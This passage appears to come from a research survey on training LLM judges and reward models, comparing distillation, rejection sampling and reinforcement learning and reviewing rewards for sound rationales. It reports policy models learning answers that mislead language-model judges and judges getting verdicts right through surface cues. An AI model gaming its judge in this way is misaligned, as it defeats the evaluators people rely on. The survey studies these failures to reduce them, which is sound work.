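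Attempts to make judges write more have lowered their scores or made little difference. Chen and colleagues added a bonus of 0.2 for rationales of more than 120 tokens and a penalty for hitting the length limit. F1 fell from 75.1 to 71.3, although agreement with people stayed at 78.3%. In *J1*, a bonus for more varied sampling produced longer, more repetitive rationales and lowered scores on all six tests, mostly by small amounts. In *Think-J*, starting from DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning instead of its short closing explanation lowered the final online score from 84.1% to 78.7%.

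Longer rationales weren't more accurate in comparisons between judges either. *J1*'s pairwise rationales levelled off at around 500 tokens and its pointwise ones were mostly between 300 and 400, but the two were about equally accurate when ties count as half. On JudgeBench, *J4R*'s main judge averaged 270 tokens and got 56.9% of pairs right in both orders, while the 32B version of RM-R1 averaged 1,792 tokens and got 54.3%.

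Some reasoning is better than none, at least for models large enough to use it. Jayarao and colleagues compared Qwen3 models with reasoning mode on and off, without training them as judges. For the 4B model, reasoning raised average accuracy on RewardBench from 79.1% to 89.7% with less than twice the computation. Accuracy rose by 19 points each on the reasoning and hard chat pairs, but by only 1 point on ordinary chat. The 0.6B model gained about 2 points on hard chat and almost nothing on safety, and stayed below 50% on both. On safety, the 4B model scored higher with a written rubric (95.3%) than with reasoning (87.7%).

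All of this evidence comes from fairly short judgements. *JudgeLRM* and *Think-J* limited training inputs to 1,024 tokens and *J1* to 4,096, far fewer than a recording of a hundred steps would take. A 300-token rationale may be long enough to compare two chat answers, but it leaves little room for a long-horizon judgement.

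## Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

Distillation trains a student judge to copy the evaluations of a stronger judge, the teacher, which supplies the student with good reasons. Reinforcement learning with an outcome reward leaves the judge to find good reasons by itself. Many developers distil first and then run reinforcement learning, but the few experiments that compare the two steps have produced different results on how much each contributes.

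### Three kinds of supervised training

Papers use "supervised fine-tuning" for three methods that teach a judge quite different things.

The simplest method is to train on labels alone. The judge reads the work and outputs a verdict or score without first writing a rationale, so the loss is −log P(verdict | the work). Some of these judges add an explanation afterwards, as the supervised baseline in *JudgeLRM* did. Chen and colleagues gave that baseline two sets of study notes on American history, one of which dates the country's founding to 1775. It scored both sets 5, then said that both were relevant and accurate. The explanation could not have affected the scores because it came after them.

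Distillation puts the teacher's reasoning before the verdict, so the student practises working towards a decision.

The remaining method, *rejection sampling*, keeps only the sampled judgements whose verdict matches the label. In its pure form, the samples come from the judge being trained, so there is no teacher. Developers can also sample from a larger model, which makes the method a form of distillation with filtering.

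### What a teacher's reasoning adds, and what it costs

Suppose a teacher reads the two answers about the French Revolution and writes that B contains a historical error. The student then has a training target at every token of that sentence. Under an outcome reward, the student would have to write the sentence by chance before training could reinforce it.

The difference in information between distillation and a right-or-wrong label grows with the length of the judgement. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, distilled a judge whose rationales averaged 982 tokens. If a student model assigned a probability of 0.9 to each token of a rationale that long, it would have about 0.15 bits to learn per token, or roughly 150 bits for the whole text. A pairwise label provides at most one bit. Much of the 150 bits would concern phrasing,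 but even a small part of them would exceed what the label provides.

Distillation also copies the teacher's mistakes. Developers usually discard judgements with the wrong verdict, but this leaves in those that reach the correct verdict for bad reasons. On HelpSteer3, between 12% and 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had unsound rationales, depending on the test. A developer who distilled that model's correct verdicts on similar data would train on about the same share of unsound rationales.

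Imitation also trains a student only to match its teacher. Reinforcement learning on labels can improve the student beyond the teacher's level.

A less obvious drawback of distillation is that the student learns from text it would not have written. It is trained to predict each token from the teacher's previous tokens, but in use it continues from its own. If each token had a 1% chance of departing from anything the teacher might have written, the student would write a 200-token rationale without a departure 13% of the time, and a 982-token one almost never. Most departures are harmless, but after a bad one the student must continue a kind of text it never saw in training. Reinforcement learning avoids this because the judge learns from its own rollouts.

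### Keeping the judgements with the right verdict

In *CompassJudger-2*, Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025) used rejection sampling on a large scale. They had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, rather than the smaller models they were training, write eight judgements for each labelled item. They prompted it to work out what the user wanted, list the strengths and weaknesses of both answers, reason from those lists and then choose. They kept the judgements with the right verdict and trained 7B and 32B models from the same family on them, together with other judging and general instruction data.

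The justification for supervised training on the kept samples comes from reinforcement learning. With a reward of 1 or 0, wrong outputs contribute nothing to the basic policy gradient (without GRPO's comparison to a group average), so it only raises the probability of right ones. Supervised training does the same. The two are strictly equivalent only when the samples come from the current version of the judge, and here they did not.

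Because the methods are related, rejection sampling also has the guessing problem. In the coin-toss example, keeping only the rationales that reach the right verdict lowers the unsound share from 40% to just 26%, and the student then trains on all the kept rationales as if they were equally good. If the student learned to reproduce this mix exactly, each further round of sampling and filtering would lower the unsound share again. The decline would be much slower if the unsound rationales followed a cue that is right 85% of the time.

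| Rounds of filtering and training | Unsound share if guesses are right 50% of the time | Unsound share if a cue is right 85% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 26% | 37% |
| 2 | 16% | 35% |
| 3 | 9% | 32% |

Taking more samples doesn't keep lucky guesses out of the training set. If a model can only guess on a pair, at least one of its eight verdicts will be right 99.6% of the time, so the pair will almost always add a lucky guess. With a hundred equally likely answers instead of two, that would happen only 8% of the time.

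Zhang and colleagues added an extra loss at the position of the verdict:

max(0, 10 − log P(right verdict) + log P(wrong verdict))

The loss reaches zero only when the judge assigns the right verdict about 22,000 times the probability of the wrong one. Training with this loss raised the 7B judge's average over four benchmarks from 69.9 to 72.1, mostly through a gain of 5.8 points on RMB. The loss applies after the rationale, whatever the rationale contains. When a lucky guess passes the filter, the loss therefore trains the judge to be almost certain of a verdict that its rationale doesn't support.

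Still, the full training recipe worked well by the usual measures. Training raised the 7B model's average score from 57.3 to 72.1 and the 32B model's from 70.9 to 73.3. Some evidence suggests that the written reasons were useful too. When three chat models revised their answers using the 7B judge's critiques, their average scores rose by between 1.0 and 3.1 points. Critiques from another 7B judge, RISE, lowered the scores of two of the three. Rewriting an answer may help a little on its own, but the contrast with RISE suggests that the content of the critiques mattered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that hallucinations in the 72B model's judgements remain a risk.

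### Adding a teacher to reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues made a more direct comparison. They used gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and treated its scores as correct. It scored answers from 0 to 9, which gave about 164,000 training examples. The students were Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. The team trained some students to output only the score, and trained others to reproduce the reference judge's reasoning and score before training them further with GRPO. For the 4B and 8B models, they also trained versions with GRPO alone.

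With s as the reference judge's score and ŝ as the student's, the reward was

R = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81, or −1 if the output contained no valid score

The team measured each judge's agreement with the reference judge on 738 held-out examples, using Krippendorff's alpha scaled so that 0 is chance agreement and 100 is perfect agreement. They then used each judge to train policy models with GRPO for up to 1,200 steps, and had the reference judge score the policy models' answers to 1,000 new requests.

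| Judge | Training | Agreement | Policy models' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, no rationale | Labels alone | 87.82 | Fell by the end |
| 14B, no rationale | Labels alone, plus written criteria for each request | 89.72 | Fell by the end |
| 4B | Reinforcement learning alone | 85.10 | Fell by the end |
| 8B | Reinforcement learning alone | 85.99 | Fell by the end |
| 4B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 85.94 | Kept rising |
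| 8B | Distillation, then reinforcement learning | 89.34 | Kept rising |

All the policy models learned to get high scores from the judge used to train them. But when that judge had been trained with labels or reinforcement learning alone, the reference judge's scores for their answers eventually fell.

A judge's agreement did not predict whether its policy models would improve. The judge with the highest agreement in the table was a 14B model with no rationale, and its policy models still lost quality. The two 4B judges differed in agreement by only 0.84 points, probably too little to mean much on 738 examples, yet one judge's policy models improved and the other's got worse.

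Longer teacher reasoning helped too. Liu and colleagues repeated the distillation with the reference judge set to reason less. The 8B student's agreement fell from 89.34 when its rationales averaged 982 tokens to 85.99 at 200 tokens and 79.88 at 43 tokens. Policy models trained with the two shorter-reasoning judges did worse on average than those trained with the 982-token judge, and their quality fell more severely with the 43-token judge than with the 200-token judge.

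#### What reinforcement learning did after distillation

After distillation, GRPO mainly reduced malformed outputs. Between 5% and 10% of the distilled judges' outputs were unusable, for example because they repeated themselves or never stopped. GRPO cut this to less than 1%. The failures may come from training the judges on text they would not have written themselves.

The reward partly explains why the repairs dominated. Suppose that in a group of eight rollouts, four match the reference score, three are off by one and one is unreadable. The matching rollouts get an advantage of 0.39, those off by one get 0.37 and the unreadable one gets −2.65, so the pressure in that group is almost entirely against the unreadable output. If such outputs occur independently at a rate of 5% to 10%, 34% to 57% of groups contain at least one. In the remaining groups, dividing by the small standard deviation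 magnifies one-point differences, so accuracy still had plenty of influence on training. The distilled judges may have had little accuracy left to gain.

#### How far the comparison goes

The high-scoring policy models had learned to produce outputs that mislead language-model judges, including the reference judge, so their rising scores are not evidence of better answers.

The result may instead reflect how closely a distilled student resembles its teacher. A policy model trained hard enough against a judge finds answers that the judge overrates. Those answers also score well with the reference judge if the two judges share the same weaknesses, but not if their weaknesses differ. On this reading, distillation passed on the teacher's weaknesses as well as its skill, and the judges trained by reinforcement learning alone may have been no easier to mislead than the distilled ones.

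The design makes the two readings hard to separate, because gpt-oss-120b supplied the labels and graded the policy models, and the distilled judges learned directly from its reasoning. They were trained on that reasoning for two or three passes, in addition to their reinforcement learning. The comparison would be fairer if people or an unrelated model graded the policy models' answers.

The feedback was also graded rather than binary. When the reference score was 8, a score of 7 earned 0.99 and a score of 0 earned 0.21. The team did train a pairwise judge with a right-or-wrong reward (and −1 for an unreadable verdict), but only after distillation. That judge chose the same answer as the reference judge 94.8% of the time, compared with 90.0% for a label-only judge of the same size. Since there was no version without distillation, the experiment can't show whether a teacher matters more or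 less when the feedback has only two values. Presumably it matters more, because two-valued feedback carries less information and leaves the judge more to learn from the teacher's text.

### A judge that did as well without a teacher

In *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that using a teacher gave almost no overall advantage. Their judge, TIR-Judge (a separate project from *J4R*), can write a short Python program, run it and read the output before continuing its rationale.

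An example from the TIR-Judge paper shows why running code is useful to a judge. A user asks for a letter written in capitals with at least 40 Os. An ordinary Qwen3-8B judge, counting without code, found 23 in the first response and 20 in the second, then concluded that the second had more and chose it. TIR-Judge's program counted 58 and 60 and found that the second response was not all in capitals, so the judge chose the first.

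The reward is close to the ordinary outcome reward. It is 1 for a correct verdict if the output has the right format and the code runs without errors in at most three calls, 0.1 for a correct verdict if either condition fails, and 0 for a wrong verdict. For questions about safety and general helpfulness, an output that uses any code can't get the full reward, which discourages pointless programs. The reward doesn't depend on whether the program tested anything relevant.

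Xu and colleagues trained two versions on about 26,000 examples, starting from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters:

- *TIR-Judge-Distill* first learned from about 10,000 judgements by Gemini 2.5 Flash, which could also run code. The team kept only judgements with the right verdict and then applied reinforcement learning.
- *TIR-Judge-Zero* had no teacher. After a round of reinforcement learning, it wrote four judgements per item. The team kept one that had the right verdict and working code, preferring those with the fewest program calls. They trained the original model on the kept judgements, applied reinforcement learning again and repeated the cycle.

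Zero alternates reinforcement learning with rejection sampling on the judge's own outputs, rather than using reinforcement learning alone. The team also tested rejection sampling alone and got only modest gains, so most of the improvement seems to need reinforcement learning.

The paper reports 24 comparisons between Zero and Distill, covering six benchmarks in pairwise and pointwise form at both model sizes. Zero scored higher in 14 of them. In pairwise form, Zero's average was 1.3 points higher than Distill's at 4B and 0.2 lower at 8B. In pointwise form, it was 1.8 points higher at 4B and 0.7 lower at 8B.

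Results differ more between subjects than these averages show. The next table gives results from RewardBench 2, where the judge picks the best of several responses. It also includes results for a preview version of the teacher.

| Judge | Instruction following | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (preview) | 55.3 | 81.1 | 90.9 |
| Distill 8B | 58.1 | 72.7 | 82.0 |
| Zero 8B | 45.6 | 84.1 | 82.7 |
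| Distill 4B | 55.0 | 78.1 | 73.1 |
| Zero 4B | 47.5 | 86.4 | 62.9 |

On mathematics, both Zero judges beat the teacher's preview version, while both distilled judges scored below it. On instruction following, the distilled judges did about as well as the preview version and far better than the Zero judges. This may be because a model can learn to check calculations without a teacher's examples, but benefits more from them when learning to break a request into its requirements. However, on another set of instruction-following pairs, Zero 4B slightly outscored Distill 4B.

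Neither version seems to have relied much on answer length. The distilled judges were about 2 points more accurate when the better answer was longer than when it was shorter. The Zero judges' accuracy differed between the two cases by 1.4 points at 4B and 0.3 points at 8B. A judge that always chose the longer answer would show a gap of 100 points. These comparisons don't test whether the judges relied on other, less familiar cues.

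Doing without a teacher took more computation. Zero trained for 29 hours and Distill for 11.

### Where training on scores falls short

*JudgeLRM* seems to provide stronger evidence for reinforcement learning. Chen and colleagues also trained a supervised version of their 7B judge on the same data. Its F1 on PandaLM was 68.0, about 7 points below the reinforcement-learning version's.

To find where the supervised version fell short, they then divided the test into five categories, such as office work and entertainment, and had a language model rate how much reasoning each judgement needed. Judgements rated 5 or more out of 10 counted as needing reasoning.

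| Category | Share needing reasoning | F1 gain from supervised training | Further gain with reinforcement learning instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office and productivity | 6.7% | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Social and professional networking | 11.5% | 8.4 | 1.7 |
| Search and information | 18.5% | 14.1 | 2.3 |
| Everyday life | 24.2% | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| Entertainment and media | 28.7% | 5.6 | 4.5 |

Supervised training tended to help less in categories where a larger share of judgements needed reasoning. That trend is loose (R² = 0.53), and with five categories it could easily be due to chance. The advantage of reinforcement learning over supervised training follows the share needing reasoning much more closely (R² = 0.95).

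The ratings are questionable. In one example, the task is to solve x³ − 4x² + 6x − 24 = 0, and the two responses are x = 2 and x = 0. The rating model gave the judgement 3 out of 10 because the answers were simple to check, but it wrongly identified x = 2 as correct. Substituting x = 2 makes the left side −20, and the only real solution is x = 4. The judgement was therefore counted as needing no reasoning, even though the rating model got it wrong.

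A larger problem with the comparison is that the supervised version scores first and explains afterwards, while the reinforcement-learning version reasons before scoring. The reinforcement-learning version's advantage on harder judgements may come from that order rather than from how it was trained. The result is good evidence against training on scores alone, but the comparison does not test distillation of a teacher's full reasoning.

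### Answers from newer models and unseen questions

Fixed tests can also overstate a trained judge's ability if they resemble its training data. A judge that supplies rewards has to score a policy model's answers, which change as the model improves. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh and colleagues tested how well judges handle such changes.

The experiments used difficult mathematics problems and a broad set of multiple-choice questions. Answers came from a group of older or smaller models, which solved 17% to 26% of the mathematics problems, and a group of stronger ones, which solved 42% to 50%. Each pair contained a right and a wrong answer from the same model. A teacher wrote judgements of these pairs, and three students learned from them in one of three ways. Supervised training used only judgements with the right verdict, DPO contrasted these with judgements that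 had the wrong verdict, and the third method combined the two. A student scored a point only if its verdict was right with the two answers shown in both orders.

On the mathematics problems, all nine judges trained on the weaker models' answers did worse on the stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 points. Stronger models probably make subtler mistakes. Retraining on the stronger models' answers helped in every case, but the gain was only 0.3 to 2.0 points with supervised training, compared with 4.0 to 7.6 points with the methods that used DPO. DPO trains a judge on bad judgements as well as good ones, which may help it make better use of new material.

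New questions caused larger losses, with judges up to 10.2 points less accurate on questions they had not seen in training than on new answers to familiar questions. Judges given supervised training usually lost the least accuracy. Part of the accuracy on familiar questions may come from another shortcut, since a judge that memorised the right final answer in training can pick the better response without checking any working.

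When answers improve, developers can keep training an existing judge instead of starting again. Singh and colleagues took DPO judges trained on weaker answers and trained them further on stronger ones, which reduced the loss on stronger answers from 1.6–5.5 points to 0.4–2.9 points. They tested no judges trained by reinforcement learning, so the study can't show whether learning from its own rollouts makes a judge more adaptable.

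### Why the comparisons disagree

The three experiments that include reinforcement learning differ in several ways at once.

| | Liu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | About 164,000 judgements with full reasoning | About 10,000 judgements with reasoning and code | Scores followed by short explanations |
| Reinforcement learning without distilled reasoning | GRPO on scores | Repeated rounds, alternating with the judge's own kept samples | GRPO on scores |
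| Code execution | No | Yes | No |
| Main test | Reference judge's scores for policy models | Fixed benchmarks | Fixed benchmark |
| Better result | With the teacher | About equal | Reinforcement learning |

The choice of base model is the least likely reason that Liu and colleagues disagree with Xu and colleagues. Both groups used Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, although Xu and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning mode.

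Tools probably made a teacher less necessary. A program that counts letters gives the judge a reliable count, which makes careful checking more accurate and increases its advantage over guessing. When Xu and colleagues ran the same reinforcement learning with and without code, the version with code did better on reasoning and instruction following and slightly worse on chat and safety. Access to code didn't help much without training, since adding it to the untrained 8B judge left its average on pairs with checkable answers almost unchanged and lowered its score on the separate instruction-following benchmark from 61.3 to 52.5. The distilled version also had code, so tools can't fully explain why Zero kept up with it.

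The teachers also had different roles. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the labels were the teacher's own opinions, so a student that saw only the scores, without the teacher's reasoning, had to infer the standards behind them. About four-fifths of TIR-Judge's training examples concern mathematics, code, other reasoning or instruction following, where the right verdict often follows from facts that a student can check for itself. Gemini, the teacher, had to work out that verdict just as the student did. Xu and colleagues also used about a sixteenth as much teacher text as Liu and colleagues, so their experiment may understate what distillation can do.

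But the main reason for the difference may be how the judges were tested. Liu and colleagues' 4B judges were also nearly equal in agreement on fixed examples, and the difference appeared only after hundreds of steps of policy training. Xu and colleagues did not train a policy model with either version. They used Zero to choose among 16 candidate answers per problem in mathematics competitions, where it did better than a 7B version of RRM, but choosing from a fixed set tests a judge far less severely than training a model on its judgements. So the two results may be compatible.

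None of these experiments measured how often correct verdicts had sound reasons, but the rates from Lai and colleagues' study offer a hint. The 32B version of RM-R1 had a lower spurious share on HelpSteer3 than RRM-32B. According to Xu and colleagues, RM-R1 learned from a teacher's judgements and RRM did not, but the two judges differ in too many other ways to credit the gap to the teacher. RM-R1's share was still about half, so distillation before reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee sound reasons.

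## Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

If a developer has a reference rationale for each training pair, the reward can depend on the judge's reasons as well as its verdict. Three papers from January and February 2026 describe methods for training judges this way: Wang and colleagues' RM-NLHF, Lai and colleagues' R-Align, and a method from the Qwen team that builds on the team's own measure of rationale consistency. In all three, a meta-judge compares the judge's rationales with the references during training, and a good rationale is rewarded only if the verdict is also right.

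### Three rewards

Let V be the ordinary outcome reward (1 or 0). The three rewards are then

RM-NLHF: R = V × (1 + λS)

Qwen team: R = V × P

R-Align: R = V × M

In RM-NLHF, S is 1 if the judge's main points match the human reviewer's with an F1 score above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets the size of the bonus. An output in the wrong format gets −1. In R-Align, M is 1 if the meta-judge finds the reference's decisive factors in the rationale, and 0 otherwise.

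P is average precision, which depends on the order of the judge's reasons. For each reason that matches a human one, we take the share of the judge's reasons, up to and including that one, that match. We add up these shares and divide by the number of human reasons. In the game advertisements example, o3 gave three of the expert's four reasons. If it had listed those three first, the shares would all be 1 and P would be 3/4 = 0.75. If it had listed two irrelevant reasons before them, the shares would be 1/3, 2/4 and 3/5, and P would drop to 0.36.

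Suppose two rollouts about the French Revolution both choose A, the right verdict. One chooses it for the human reviewer's reason, that B contains a historical error. The other calls both answers accurate and gets the verdict right by luck, because it prefers A's structure.

| Judgement | Outcome reward | RM-NLHF | Qwen team | R-Align |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 | 1 |
| Lucky | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

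A lucky verdict still earns 1 under RM-NLHF, so whether training encourages it depends on the rest of the group. The next table gives the GRPO advantages for all eight rollouts in the original example. (R-Align actually uses PPO, a related method that compares each reward with a learned prediction instead of a group average.)

| Rollouts | Verdict and rationale | Outcome reward | RM-NLHF, λ = 0.5 | RM-NLHF, λ = 1 | Qwen team or R-Align |
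|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | Right and sound | 0.58 | 0.96 | 1.12 | 1.29 |
| 4, 5, 6 | Right but lucky | 0.58 | 0.11 | −0.16 | −0.77 |
| 7, 8 | Wrong | −1.73 | −1.61 | −1.44 | −0.77 |

Training still slightly encourages the lucky rollouts at λ = 0.5 and slightly discourages them at λ = 1, with the change at λ = 2/3. In general, RM-NLHF discourages a lucky verdict when λ times the share of sound, correct rollouts exceeds the share of wrong verdicts. If every verdict in the group is right and some of the rationales are sound, any positive λ is enough, whereas the judge would learn nothing from such a group with the outcome reward alone.

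The other two rewards give a lucky verdict the same score as a wrong one. This is stricter, but on hard pairs, none of the eight rollouts may give a reason on the reference list. All the rewards are then zero, and GRPO provides no training signal from the pair, even about the verdict. RM-NLHF would still train the judge on which answer was better.

All three rewards give nothing to rollout 7, which found the historical error but chose B.

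### What happens to the reasons

Lai and colleagues compared three versions of each judge: the original model, the same model trained with an outcome reward, and the same model trained with R-Align. The two trained versions used the same data and settings. Gemini 3 Pro was too expensive to serve as the meta-judge throughout training, so GPT-OSS-120B took that role. The results on HelpSteer3 were:

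| Judge | Accuracy | Spurious correctness | Right verdict and sound rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 72.9% | 45.8% | 39.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, outcome reward | 72.9% | 44.6% | 40.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, R-Align | 73.1% | 34.6% | 47.8% |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 74.1% | 40.0% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-14B, outcome reward | 75.5% | 46.9% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, R-Align | 76.3% | 29.2% | 54.0% |

The outcome reward made the 14B judge more accurate but its reasoning less sound. Its spurious rate also rose by about 9 points on both RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference. The 8B judge's rate changed much less, falling by 1.2 points on HelpSteer3 and rising by 1.3 and 2.2 points on the other two benchmarks. These changes could be due to chance. So outcome rewards don't always make a judge's reasons worse, although in this study they never made them much better.

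R-Align lowered the spurious rate in all six comparisons with the original models, without meaningful loss of accuracy. Some of this improvement is expected, because Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references for both training and testing, and a judge can learn which reasons that model tends to present as decisive. On HelpSteer3, the trained 14B judge's spurious rate was still about the same as that of the thinking version of DeepSeek-V3.2 (29.5%) and more than twice that of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

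The Qwen team tracked the quality of the judges' reasons throughout training. It trained one judge with the outcome reward and another with V × P, using human comments from HelpSteer3 that it had split into checklists. The two judges' outcome rewards followed almost the same curve, but their rationale scores diverged, and the outcome-trained judge finished about 24% below the other. The team read that judge's rationales and found that it had stopped doing laborious checks and relied instead on cues that took less work to check.

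This is consistent with Wen and colleagues' theorem, which applies only when sound reasoning is right more often than unsound reasoning. The matching curves suggest that on these training pairs, careful checking and surface cues led to the right verdict about equally often. If so, the outcome reward hardly favours careful checking over surface cues.

DeepSeek-R1 scored the judge's rationales against the human checklists before and after training. The original model's consistency was 0.251, which fell to 0.211 with the outcome reward and rose to 0.372 with the combined one. On creative writing, a new domain for the judge, the outcome reward lowered consistency from 0.239 to 0.168, while the combined reward raised it to 0.253. Training on reasons therefore prevented the decline in the new domain, but improved consistency much less there than in the training domain.

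DeepSeek-R1 also labelled flaws in individual reasons. One-sided praise, in which the judge praises one answer without comparing it with the other, made up 17.8% of reasons before training, 62.0% after training with the outcome reward, and 0.05% after training with the combined reward. The drop with the combined reward may be partly due to the checklists, which contained only problems with the answers, so a judge trained on them had little to gain from praising anything.

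### Gains in accuracy

Better reasons also led to better verdicts, at least on some tests. The Qwen team's judges scored as follows:

| Starting model | Reward | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome | 83.6% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | Outcome × rationale | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome | 84.9% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Outcome × rationale | 87.1% | 82.0% |

The gains of 9.1 and 6.3 points on JudgeBench are large for judges that earned nearly identical outcome rewards in training. This is probably because the cues that worked on HelpSteer3 help less on JudgeBench's hard reasoning pairs, where a judge has to check the answers.

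Wang and colleagues found a smaller effect. They trained a 7B judge on about 164,000 pairs, with and without the bonus for reasons, and tested both versions on seven benchmarks. The bonus raised the average score by about 1.9 points. It helped on every benchmark, by between 0.4 points (on social media replies) and 3.2 points (on RewardBench 2). The paper's printed averages differ by more, 3.2 points, because it gives 64.8% for the judge trained with the bonus (RM-NLHF), whose seven listed scores average 63.4%. The printed average for the outcome-only judge, 61.6%, is correct.

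The correction matters more for the team's other comparisons. One of them tests the rule that a judge gets no credit for its reasons when its verdict is wrong. Wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques, so a match between a wrong judgement and the human critique is probably a meta-judge error. Without this rule, Wang and colleagues' judge averaged 62.8%, which is 2.0 points below the printed average but only 0.6 below the corrected one. The training curves are better evidence for the rule, since without it the judge's similarity to human critiques stopped improving and sometimes declined late in training.

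Rewarding only the rationale is riskier. When the Qwen team tried it, its judge began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasons. A judge can earn that reward by writing a good comparison and then choosing either answer.

### Scoring reasons without a reference

Most preference datasets contain no written human critiques. Only about 36,000 of the pairs in RM-NLHF's training set, or 22%, had them. In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues gave the bonus only on pairs with critiques and used the ordinary outcome reward for the rest. This did worse than using the outcome reward everywhere. They attribute this to conflicting reward signals, although GRPO only compares rollouts for the same pair, so the difference in scale between the two rewards shouldn't matter by itself.

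Their solution is a second model, MetaRM, that scores the judge's critiques on pairs with no human critique. It starts as a copy of the judge with the last layer replaced so that it outputs a number. It then learns to predict, from the request, both answers and the judge's critique, the reward that the critique earned when compared with a human one. If the verdict is right, the judge receives MetaRM's prediction or 1, whichever is larger.

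The judge's writing changes during training, so a frozen MetaRM soon has to score critiques unlike those it learned from. Wang and colleagues found that its agreement with reference-based scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro gradually declined. They therefore update MetaRM at every training step, using new rollouts on the pairs with human critiques, before it scores rollouts on the pairs without them. With these updates, its accuracy stayed high.

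The smaller experiment pretended that half of HelpSteer3 had no critiques. The table gives average accuracy over the seven benchmarks.

| Reward on the half without critiques | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 53.5% | 61.7% |
| Verdict plus frozen MetaRM | 54.9% | 62.7% |
| Verdict plus updated MetaRM | 55.5% | 63.6% |
| MetaRM's prediction alone | 55.8% | 61.4% |

Updating MetaRM added less than a point over keeping it frozen. Relying on MetaRM's prediction alone gave the best result for one model and the worst for the other. The second model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 was 35.6%, compared with 52.0% when using the updated MetaRM and the verdict together. Updating MetaRM faster, with a higher learning rate and two passes over each batch, lowered the Qwen judge's average to 54.1%.

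This experiment took both halves from the same dataset. In the full training run, MetaRM learned from HelpSteer3 and then scored critiques about safety, mathematics, code and other material from different sources. The accuracy measurements covered only HelpSteer3, so they can't show how accurate MetaRM's scores were on the other sources. Wang and colleagues also tried training MetaRM on the other datasets, with targets based on the verdict alone. The corrected average differs by 0.1 points, which isn't evidence either way.

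The extra scoring slows training. If it runs alongside the judge's sampling, a training step takes 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7B model, and 766 instead of 655 for the 32B model.

### Training policy models with these judges

The main evidence for rewarding sound reasons comes from using judges to supply rewards. All three teams trained policy models with rewards from their own judges and from outcome-trained ones.

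Lai and colleagues started from a Qwen3-8B policy that averaged 53.9 on eight tests of mathematics, science, code, instruction following and conversation.

| Judge that supplied the reward | 8B judge | 14B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.1 | 59.1 |
| Outcome reward | 57.6 | 59.4 |
| R-Align | 59.7 | 61.7 |

The policy models did about as well with the original, untrained judges as with judges trained on an outcome reward. R-Align improved on the outcome-trained judges by 2.1 and 2.3 points.

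The averages include some losses. With the 8B judges, R-Align's policy scored 3.4 points lower than the outcome-trained judge's policy on instruction following and 3.3 points lower on a multi-turn conversation test. It scored 4.9 points higher on WildBench and 6.4 points higher on Arena-Hard, but language models grade both of those tests, so the policy may partly have learned to mislead judges, as in Liu and colleagues' experiment. It also scored 5.9 points higher on the 2025 AIME problems, and misleading a judge can't explain that gain because those problems have known answers. Training with the outcome-trained judge had lowered the policy's AIME score, and R-Align recovered most of that loss but still left the policy 3.4 points below its score before training.

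The Qwen team used its 30B judges to train a policy model for 90 steps. On the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, the policy scored 62.0% with the outcome-trained judge and 69.1% with the other judge. On the hard prompts, the scores were 19.1% and 21.2%, with overlapping confidence intervals. The team suggests that creative requests contain many small constraints, such as required elements or word limits, which a judge may ignore if it isn't rewarded for checking them.

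Wang and colleagues compared their two policy models after 100 training steps each, using four language models to judge pairs of answers. On average, the judges chose the RM-NLHF policy's answer 52.3% of the time and the other policy's answer 39.4% of the time; the rest were ties. The margin varied widely by judge, from 23 points with Gemini 3 Pro and 17 with GPT-5.1 to under 6 with Qwen3 Max and Kimi K2.5. A bias toward longer answers doesn't explain the result, since the RM-NLHF policy's answers were shorter.

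The team also tested its judges without training a policy. Each judge chose the best of eight programs for each problem in HumanEval+, which uses tests to check whether programs are correct. The RM-NLHF judge's choices passed 86.0% of the time, and the outcome-trained judge's choices passed 75.0% of the time. A single program from the same model passed 77.1% of the time, slightly more often than the outcome-trained judge's choices.

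### Teaching the judge token by token

These combined rewards are more informative than a verdict label, but each still scores the whole rationale with a single number. In September 2026, Hong and colleagues published a method that gives separate feedback at every token, using only the annotators' short explanations of their preferences.

They call it self-distillation, because the same model acts as both student and teacher. The student reads the two answers and writes a judgement as usual. The teacher is a copy that also sees the annotator's explanation. It doesn't write a judgement of its own. Instead, it reads the student's judgement and, at each position, gives the probabilities it would have assigned to the next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The loss at each position is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence:

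loss = Σ P(token | student) × log(P(token | student) / P(token | teacher))

The sum runs over all possible next tokens, and the loss is zero where student and teacher agree.

Suppose the student is about to name its main criterion for judging the French Revolution answers. It gives "structure" a probability of 0.8 and "accuracy" 0.2. The teacher, which has read that B contains historical inaccuracies, gives "structure" 0.1 and "accuracy" 0.9. The loss is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.9) ≈ 1.36, so training pushes the student strongly towards "accuracy" at this exact point. In rollout 7, the teacher would probably give the sentence about the error a high probability and the verdict a low one, whereas an outcome reward penalises both.

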